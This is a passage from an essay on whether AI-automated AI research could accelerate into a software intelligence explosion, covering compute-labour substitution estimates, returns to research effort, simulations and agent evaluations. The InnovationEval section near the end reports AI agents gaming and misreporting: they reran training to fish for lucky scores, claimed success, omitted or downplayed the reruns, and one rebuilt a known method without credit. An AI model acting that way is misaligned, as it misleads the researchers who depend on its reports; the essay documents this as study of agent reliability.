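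Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 company-years. For labour, they used estimates of total headcount from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They calculated wages from the accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), and filled in the rest from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental cost per operation of the chips each company was probably using.

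Compute was harder to estimate. For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for the models each company released in a year, and repeated the previous year's figure if there was no major release. They had no similar estimates for experimental compute. According to a news report, OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, so they assumed that experimental compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year.

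Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make labour an easy replacement for compute. With a = 0.5, ten times the labour would make progress about 4.6 times as fast, and there would be no ceiling on the speedup from adding more labour.

### Why a second model gives the opposite answer

The baseline counts operations, but the number of operations that a useful experiment needs may grow with the company's models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

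E = x · K/T

T is training compute, and x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size of the main run, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero, so it is consistent with perfect complements.

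A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support both answers. Its headcount grows tenfold, while its experimental and training compute each grow a thousandfold. Wages stay the same, and the cost of chips per operation falls to a tenth.

| | Counting operations | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100x |
| Amount per researcher | Rises 100x | Falls to a tenth |
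| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0.5 |

The company now spends ten times as much on compute per researcher, whether we measure compute in operations or experiments. If we count operations, compute has become cheaper and its share of the budget has risen, so it must be replacing labour. If we count experiments, the company is spending more on them even though each has become much more expensive. It evidently couldn't use researchers instead, so compute and labour must be complements.

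The choice between the models therefore depends on whether small experiments of a fixed size remain informative as the main run grows. If they do, operations are the right thing to count. If experiments have to grow with the main run, a company with a fixed number of them won't get far by adding researchers. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. They consider the baseline's data somewhat better, though.

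The data for the second model are very weak. Because experimental compute is always a third of training compute and the model holds x fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments per company never changes. The same series appears on both sides of the regression, once as training compute and once, divided by three, as experimental compute. These cancel out, so the estimated elasticity depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices. This also makes the model's fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) much less impressive than it looks.

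The assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as training is doubtful too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The two figures may define training differently, and a ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect the results. But if companies now use more compute for experiments relative to final runs than they used to, both estimates could be wrong.

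The baseline estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, it fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, it fell to 0.89, just inside the range where compute and labour are complements. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, which is true of their second model but not of this one. Nearly all the variables also move steadily in one direction, so the 27 company-years contain much less information than 27 independent observations would. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

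### Smaller experiments

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute will hold research back less than economists' estimates suggest. He thinks the substitution parameter p is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but he calls his piece a rough research note and says bottlenecks could appear much sooner or later than he expects.

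He argues, among other things, that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they could learn to extrapolate from runs that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, abundant AI labour would increase x. If x rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the same cluster could run ten times as many informative experiments.

Davidson also has a historical argument. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. He says algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were a true bottleneck, but it didn't.

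But the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, which could have kept measured progress fast even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas. The number of experiments may also have fallen less inside the leading companies, which matter most here, than in the world as a whole.

Extrapolation also has limits. If Josephson is right that the most valuable improvements take the most compute to validate, small tests could lead a team to reject them, as in the invented example of method B. Extra labour can reduce some of the errors in such tests by tuning each method properly, but researchers still can't measure how a method performs at a size where nobody has trained a model.

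### Better choice of experiments

A large AI workforce could also get more from each experiment. Davidson expects it to produce better ideas, design better tests and stop unpromising runs early. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests already provide some small-scale evidence that better judgment can replace chips, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human results with less than half the compute.

How much further this can go depends on how much compute research now wastes on ideas that fail. If one idea in 20 works, perfect taste in choosing which ideas to test would save 95% of the compute, a twentyfold improvement in efficiency. To go beyond that, AI systems would have to come up with ideas that bring larger gains.

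Davidson credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a more extreme version of the argument. With unlimited AI workers, a company could simulate experiments without a cluster by having the workers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. So labour can in principle replace compute entirely, and the formula's ceiling can't be exactly right for infinite labour. Davidson doesn't think anyone could do this in practice. An AI system performs billions of operations to write a single word, so using it for arithmetic would take far more computation than it saved, and that computation needs chips.

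### More efficient code

If AI systems make training algorithms twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Forethought treats this as a serious problem for the sceptics, who assume that an essential input to research stays fixed. If that input is the number of experiments, software progress increases it.

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the main training run by the same factor. If a company uses the gain to build a more capable model, its experiments must scale up to match, so it can run no more of them than before. If it instead keeps its best model at the same level of capability for a while, it can use the saved compute to run more experiments. This helps only as long as experiments on models of that level remain useful for finding the next improvement.

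Some of the gains from research labour are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code uses the chips at 50% of their potential, improving it can at most double its efficiency. And if training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, cutting one to almost no compute at most doubles the overall efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again, so the case for labour making up for compute is stronger for new methods than for tidier code. But new methods also take the most compute to test.

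### Evidence from other industries

The sceptics' numbers come mostly from industries that have little in common with AI research. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of p for labour and capital range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With a = 0.5, these values would limit software progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times today's speed. One well-known study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, which corresponds to a p of about −0.4 and a limit of five or six times today's speed.

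Davidson gives several reasons not to transfer these figures to AI:

- Economists usually estimate p from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while full automation could change it by many orders of magnitude.
- Factory studies measure the effect of more workers. They don't measure the effect of workers who are smarter or think faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast (the median answer) if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
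- Over longer periods, estimates tend to come out closer to p = 0. The economist Charles Jones suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of labour well at first, but later invent ways of working that suit it. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

The first of these is a strong reason for doubt. In the formula with a = 0.5, doubling labour raises output by 41% at p = 0, by 40% at p = −0.2 and by 37% at p = −0.5. Hardly any real data could distinguish these cases, yet with unlimited labour, output has no ceiling at p = 0, a ceiling of 32x at p = −0.2 and a ceiling of 4x at p = −0.5. The factory estimates are therefore nearly useless as evidence for either Davidson's range or the sceptics'.

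His point about reorganisation is incomplete. To learn which small experiments predict the results of large ones, researchers have to run some large ones, and these take just as long on the same cluster however fast the researchers think. A factory that adapts over ten years also buys new machines, which a company with fixed compute can't do. The survey answers are guesses by eight people about a situation none of them has seen.

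The history of AI gives better evidence that p isn't very negative, at least if K is measured in operations. Training compute has grown four to five times a year, or more than a millionfold in a decade. Suppose experimental compute grew a millionfold and labour a hundredfold, and that the two were equally important at the start. With p = −0.4, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that a company should spend only about 2% of its research budget on compute. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that frontier companies spend 59 to 75%. A sceptic can avoid this problem by measuring K in near-frontier experiments, which haven't grown as operations have, but that returns us to the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two models.

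### How low could the ceiling be?

Davidson relies heavily on the maximum speed the formula implies. A ceiling of 6x would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, set to work today, couldn't make software improve seven times as fast. After discussing with AI researchers what so much labour could do, he finds any ceiling below 10x implausible and is doubtful about any below 30x. With a = 0.5, ceilings of 10x and 30x correspond to p of about −0.3 and −0.2.

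This argument rests on intuition, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. It also depends on a, labour's weight in the formula. If companies minimise their costs, a equals labour's share of research spending, which is about a third if Ho and Whitfill are right that compute takes two-thirds. At p = −0.2, the ceiling then falls from 32x to 7.6x. Keeping it above 10x would require p to be higher than about −0.18, and keeping it above 30x would require p to be higher than −0.12. Someone who accepts this compute share and shares Davidson's intuition about the maximum speed should therefore think labour and compute are even easier to substitute than he does, while someone who is more confident about p = −0.2 should accept a ceiling that Davidson finds implausible.

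He also argues that the production function is misleading because it describes a chain limited by its weakest link. AI research may have several routes to progress, and compute is a bottleneck only if all of them need a lot of it. A company might extrapolate from small runs, build better tools around existing models, or have its models generate data for further training.

The alternatives to more compute may depend on compute more than they appear to, since generating data takes compute and so does training on it. An alternative can also help for a while and then stop producing gains. Each one involves many kinds of work, which is why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the tasks within AI research as complements, so that neglecting one task holds back the whole project. That model covers AI replacing human labour and leaves out experimental compute, though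 the paper too mentions that such compute could be a strong complement to labour.

### Epoch AI's view

Researchers at Epoch AI give more weight to the factory evidence. In a passage that Davidson quotes, they argue that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson couldn't reproduce the tenfold figure, and it doesn't follow from the production function alone, which limits the pace of progress but not the total. A company progressing five times as fast as today would pass a tenfold improvement fairly soon. The claim needs a further assumption about how quickly ideas become harder to find, which also determines whether progress can sustain itself.

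Their other argument comes from the history of computing. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. This may be because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. If so, software progress would become harder without new hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but the similar rates alone are weak evidence for it. Growing investment in computing could have paid for both more chips and more programmers, so the two would have risen together even if neither needed the other.

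Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, think the existing estimates are too poor to settle the matter, but they see two ways forecasters could overstate the effect of AI labour. One is to give compute too little weight. If its weight is two-thirds rather than half, ten times the labour gives only 2.2x instead of 3.2x, even without a ceiling. The other is to ignore the time research takes. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The production function doesn't account for this waiting, which would remain even if a company had plenty of chips but had to run its experiments one after another.

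### Measuring substitutability directly

The easiest proposal to carry out comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who suggest asking people who manage AI research how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The answers would help establish how much weight each input has today. They would also show whether the inputs are perfect complements, since doubling only one would then achieve nothing. But the answers couldn't distinguish mild complements from Cobb-Douglas, because no manager can tell a 41% improvement from a 37% one. Asking about a hundred times the researchers would separate the cases much better, but managers would have no experience to base an answer on.

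An experiment could help measure how far research labour can make up for limited compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well. Randomisation matters because companies normally give more chips to the projects and people they already think are best, so in a simple comparison, some of the progress due to researchers' talent would appear to come from the chips.

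In such an experiment, the thing to look for is whether extra labour helps more when compute is plentiful. With a = 0.5, the production function predicts the following gains from ten times the labour:

| p | With 1/100 of the usual compute | With the usual compute | With 100 times the usual compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 8.8x | 4.3x | 1.4x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| −0.5 (complements) | 1.1x | 2.3x | 7.0x |

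These differences are large enough to show up even in a noisy experiment, provided that the budgets vary widely. Hiring ten times as many people for half the teams would be extremely expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour, which is cheaper and is the kind of labour that forecasters want to know about. The organisers would have to count the chips that the AI workers use, or they would mistake extra compute for extra labour. They would also have to test each team's method in a larger model than the team could train, because otherwise the teams with little compute would get full credit for tricks that work only at small scale.

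That last step is a version of another experiment that Ho and Whitfill want, which would test how many algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, compute is less of a bottleneck than the second of Whitfill and Wu's models implies. Existing records might provide some evidence without new training runs, for instance by showing whether software progress comes mainly from the companies with the most compute or follows particular researchers when they change employers. But a proper test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

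## Could automated research keep accelerating if compute stopped growing?

The production function gives the pace of progress for a given amount of labour. Once AI systems do the research, the amount of labour also depends on progress, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. On a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if useful labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

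### Why r has to exceed 1

Eth and Davidson explain this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who write two papers a month. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

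| AI researchers | Each doubling takes 3x the papers | 2x the papers | 1.5x the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| 8 | 54 papers, 6.75 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.75 papers, 0.84 months |

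Progress keeps slowing if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but keeps speeding up if it takes only 1.5 times as many. In the second case, the months in the last column never add up to more than eight, however many rows we add, so the toy model reaches infinite efficiency in eight months. Real software has limits, so a real acceleration would have to end.

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the three cases above, r settles at about 0.63, 1 and 1.71.

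Economists describe the same process with an equation:

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of the software, R is current research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If AI systems do all the research and compute doesn't hold them back, R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S gives

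growth rate of S = c · S^(λ − β)

with a different constant. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Since r = λ/β, this is the same as r > 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Progress could be very fast for a while even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. With r = 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

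### Estimates from human research

Nobody can measure r for fully automated research yet, but the same equation can describe research by people. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty. That means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

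Epoch AI made most of the existing estimates this way, using the number of researchers or papers in a field as a proxy for research effort. Eth and Davidson rely on Epoch's older estimates and give the most weight to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill later added estimates for language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
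| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Computer vision (older) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Game-playing AI, use of data (older) | 1.6 | |
| Solvers for logical formulas (older) | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation (older) | 1.1 | |
| Computer chess (older) | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind language models. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research Epoch counted, the true value of r is higher than these estimates.

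Most of these estimates of software progress also measure reductions in the compute needed to *train* a model, whereas the toy model depends on reductions in the compute needed to *run* an AI researcher. A company can use more efficient training to make a more capable model, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it is unclear how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. They assume that doubling training efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers, and call that assumption potentially questionable.

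### The threefold correction for compute

In the equation, R covers all research inputs, including experimental compute. If AI systems take over the labour while the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling S doesn't double R. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which output has no ceiling, doubling the labour raises effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The condition for acceleration becomes r/3 > 1.

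This correction puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. The estimate for language models, for example, falls from 1.9 to 0.63. If labour and compute are complements, the returns fall further as labour grows.

Ho and Whitfill also calculated r from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget after late 2022. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of 0.85 a year (a factor of 2.3), compute at 1.3 (a factor of 3.7) and software efficiency at about 1.1 (a factor of 3). With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on staff, research effort grew at about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. Dividing by three gives 0.32.

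The staff had more chips every year, so their progress came partly from compute. Counting only staff ignores that contribution and gives 1.1/0.85, or 1.3, which implies an explosion. Estimates based on the number of researchers in a field have the same problem, and for those a threefold cut may be too small.

One objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. A fuller model of research at constant compute separates three effects of accumulating ideas: new ideas become harder to find, the same chips can run more experiments, and the AI researchers become more effective. Progress accelerates if the second and third effects together outweigh the first.

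But experiments also needed less and less compute during the years these estimates cover. Without those savings, ideas would have become harder to find even faster, so the measured β already includes their effect. Adding it separately would count it twice, unless a company with fixed compute could turn better software into extra experiments more easily than companies did in the past. That might happen if the company stopped using efficiency gains to train more capable models that need larger experiments.

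The effect on AI researchers is different, because people did nearly all the past research and better software didn't make them smarter. If each doubling of software efficiency only doubles the effective number of AI researchers, the corrected estimates of 0.32 and 0.63 stand. To raise them to 1, each doubling would have to multiply useful research labour by about nine or three, respectively. A threefold gain is imaginable if systems become more capable as well as more numerous, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one. There is no historical record from which to measure such a gain.

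### How much improvement a fixed stock of compute allows

Scale-dependent improvements are another reason to lower r. The experiments by Gundlach's team imply that efficiency doubled about half as many times at a fixed 10^18 FLOP as at the compute levels companies actually reached. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, halving software growth without changing research effort also halves r. The corrected estimate for language models would then be about 0.3. Chan and colleagues accept that estimates made during rapid compute growth are biased upwards for this reason.

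But if compute stopped growing now, it would stop at a level hundreds of millions of times higher than 10^18 FLOP, and there may be improvements at that level that nobody has found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the dependence on compute with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) · T

The formula calculates capability by multiplying T by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, both in arbitrary units. Suppose T is fixed at 100 and A starts at 10, so capability is 1,000. Researchers can raise capability to 10,000 by improving A to 100, but after that, better algorithms won't raise it further without more compute. If T were fixed at 1,000 instead, they could raise capability to 1,000,000.

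So even in this pessimistic model, progress continues for a while after compute stops growing if algorithms have fallen behind compute. Nobody has measured whether they have. The Chinchilla correction shows that they can, because it fixed a mistake that was hard to notice in small runs but wasted a lot of compute by about 10^23 FLOP. Training runs are now thousands of times larger than that, and researchers have had little time to look for similar mistakes.

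Testing might also become easier. While final training runs keep growing, researchers have to extrapolate to a size that nobody has tried. If the runs stopped growing, an experiment at 1% of full scale would still be at 1% a year later, and full-scale results would remain useful. But full-scale experiments would still be scarce. A company that used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs could run nine full-scale experiments for each final run, or 900 at 1% of full scale, and millions of automated researchers would have to share them.

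Past progress may also understate what researchers could achieve on fixed compute, because they had little reason to try. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found improvements that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. If they expected it to stop growing, they might look for better ways to use what they had, as academic researchers already do.

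The NanoGPT speedrun gives this idea some support, since its participants deliberately optimise a small model and have found larger gains than Gundlach's experiments imply. But its yearly gain was modest, and far fewer people work on it than on frontier models, so it can't show what a large workforce would find.

### Simulations of full automation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research at a company whose compute stays fixed. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, all as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the research labour by 900.

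The simulation has three main inputs:

- The initial jump in the pace of software progress is between 2x and 32x, with a median of 8x. The evidence is mostly opinion. Five researchers, asked about the effect on AI progress as a whole, gave answers from 2x to 20x.
- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This already includes a reduction for limited compute and an increase for AI systems becoming smarter, so the threefold correction shouldn't be applied again in full.
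- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits. r falls steadily as software improves, and reaches zero at the limit.

In the simulation, software alone has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years' worth. Forethought considers the model a rough calculation and doesn't have much confidence in the exact numbers.

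The three-year result depends less on r than the ten-year result does. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress. A company whose software improved eight times as fast as before would make that much progress in nine months, even if the pace never increased again. Given Forethought's range, the chance of an initial jump above 6x is about 60%. The ten-year result usually requires r to stay high while software becomes more than ten billion times as efficient.

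The simulation uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, so labour can always make up for some of the missing compute. If labour and compute are instead complements, the initial jump could be much smaller and progress could slow sooner. A software limit close to today's level would have a similar effect.

Chan and colleagues leave out the initial jump and calculate how long the feedback alone would take to speed progress up to ten times today's pace. They average Ho and Whitfill's uncorrected estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach that speed after about 17 months.

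They say this assumes that r stays high and no other bottleneck emerges. They discuss compute separately and find the evidence on it mixed. But if we include Ho and Whitfill's correction, which cuts the effect of labour to a third, each doubling takes 46% longer than the last, and the pace never reaches ten times today's.

The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, while most models assume that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17 if λ were 1, and almost four years if λ were 0.5. So even a precise estimate of r wouldn't be enough to predict how quickly an explosion would unfold.

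The size of the automated workforce is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of human research. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the number of tokens needed is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate applies only once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, and it assumes they use all the chips that now serve customers.

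### The strength of the loop in 2026

AI already does part of the research, so the feedback loop might sustain itself before automation is complete. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its current strength by multiplying three numbers:

1. The returns to research effort.
2. The increase in research effort from a more capable model.
3. The increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests. The relationship between ECI and training compute implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort therefore has to double whenever efficiency doubles, or rise by about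 15% for each ECI point.

They then compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. Multiplying the three numbers gives a strength of 0.56, so the loop adds to progress but can't sustain an acceleration. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

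This result depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the gain applies only to human work, which is one part of research. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per ECI point. But Epoch AI's best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, not threefold. That would more than double the returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so the reported 9% would exceed it. With both changes, the strength is about 0.4.

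The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may be worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow, and think a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future. They also assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute would. This may not be true if the improvements are scale-dependent.

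Running more copies of a model is another way to strengthen the loop, but the early evidence isn't encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. From interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour, and the returns to spending on that labour diminished much more slowly than the returns to spending on agents. If this also holds for larger projects, a company with a million copies of today's best model would soon run out of ideas that the model could find.

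An acceleration might also be narrow. Algorithm design and mathematics give AI systems quick and reliable feedback, but many other kinds of work don't. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could keep improving faster while broader capabilities lag behind, for instance because there isn't enough data to learn them from. Measuring r on a few benchmarks wouldn't reveal whether the acceleration was narrow or broad.

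### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

Using a single r assumes that many mediocre AI researchers are equivalent to a few excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this assumption by splitting software progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

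If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers grows, but their progress is limited by how quickly people finish the tasks AI can't do. Improving only capability lets AI do more of those tasks, but spreads the same AI workforce across more work. An explosion therefore requires r to exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability, and the lower of the two values determines how progress changes in the long run.

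For efficiency, the paper divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 to get an r of 1.07. For capability, it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. It uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. After attributing 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, it gets an r of 3.45.

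Both values exceed 1, but the uncertainty is large. The paper drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. According to the paper, this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

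The capability estimate relies on METR's tasks having the same mix of lengths as real AI research. METR chose those tasks to test models, so there's no particular reason to expect this. But capability could be much lower than estimated and still pass. Efficiency barely passes. The 0.92 is based on four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 9% a year, for improvements that don't depend on scale, to 222% a year, for the falling cost of running models. The lowest would give an r of only 0.1.

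The efficiency calculation has the same problem of counting only staff. Dividing by Ho and Whitfill's figure for the combined growth of staff and compute lowers r from 1.07 to 0.8. If experimental compute, which the model leaves out, accounts for two-thirds of research effort and doesn't grow, r falls further to about 0.27, and no improvement in capability could make up for that within the model.

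## How much AI research can AI systems do today?

Simulations of an intelligence explosion start with AI systems that can do all of a researcher's work. Today's systems can do some of it very well, but the measured share depends on how closely the test resembles research. Agents do best when the task is to raise their score on a fixed metric. They have more trouble inventing a method as good as one that people have already found, and still more answering a question with no score attached. AI companies also record how often agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own researchers give them.

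### Raising a fixed score

When a program can score every attempt, agents sometimes do better than experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents beat people at optimising models like GPT-2, at using weak models to train stronger ones, and at improving the tools and instructions of an automated research system.

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this AI safety problem with today's models by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. In Anthropic's Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, several agents worked in parallel on the training method, and a program scored each attempt by how well the stronger model then performed. In a limited comparison, the agents did better than people had. This is real safety research, but people had already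 done the difficult work of defining a numerical score for the problem.

AI systems also made their first gains with few resources in TasteVal and in METR's NanoGPT experiment. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Matching a known advance

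In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a new machine-learning method by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the target as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to devise their own post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline, and Epoch compared their improvement with SDPO's.

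To keep the agents from copying SDPO, Epoch used two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and blocked their internet access. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times what TasteVal allowed per attempt.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the improvements that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

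Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above their average and will look like an improvement over a single run of the baseline. Both agents knew this would inflate their results, according to their records. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its own.

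The reports also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that they did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much confusion. Either way, a researcher would have to check everything before using it, which removes some of the benefit of having an agent do the work.

Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it.

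One method is a narrow basis for judging automated research, and Owen and Bye expect recent models to be far better at the task than those of a year earlier. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits affected Epoch's test, an unrestricted version might have done better, but this wouldn't explain Sol's result.

### Reliability across runs

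An agent that fails once might succeed on another attempt. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) measured how often this happens by running an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each of five research problems.

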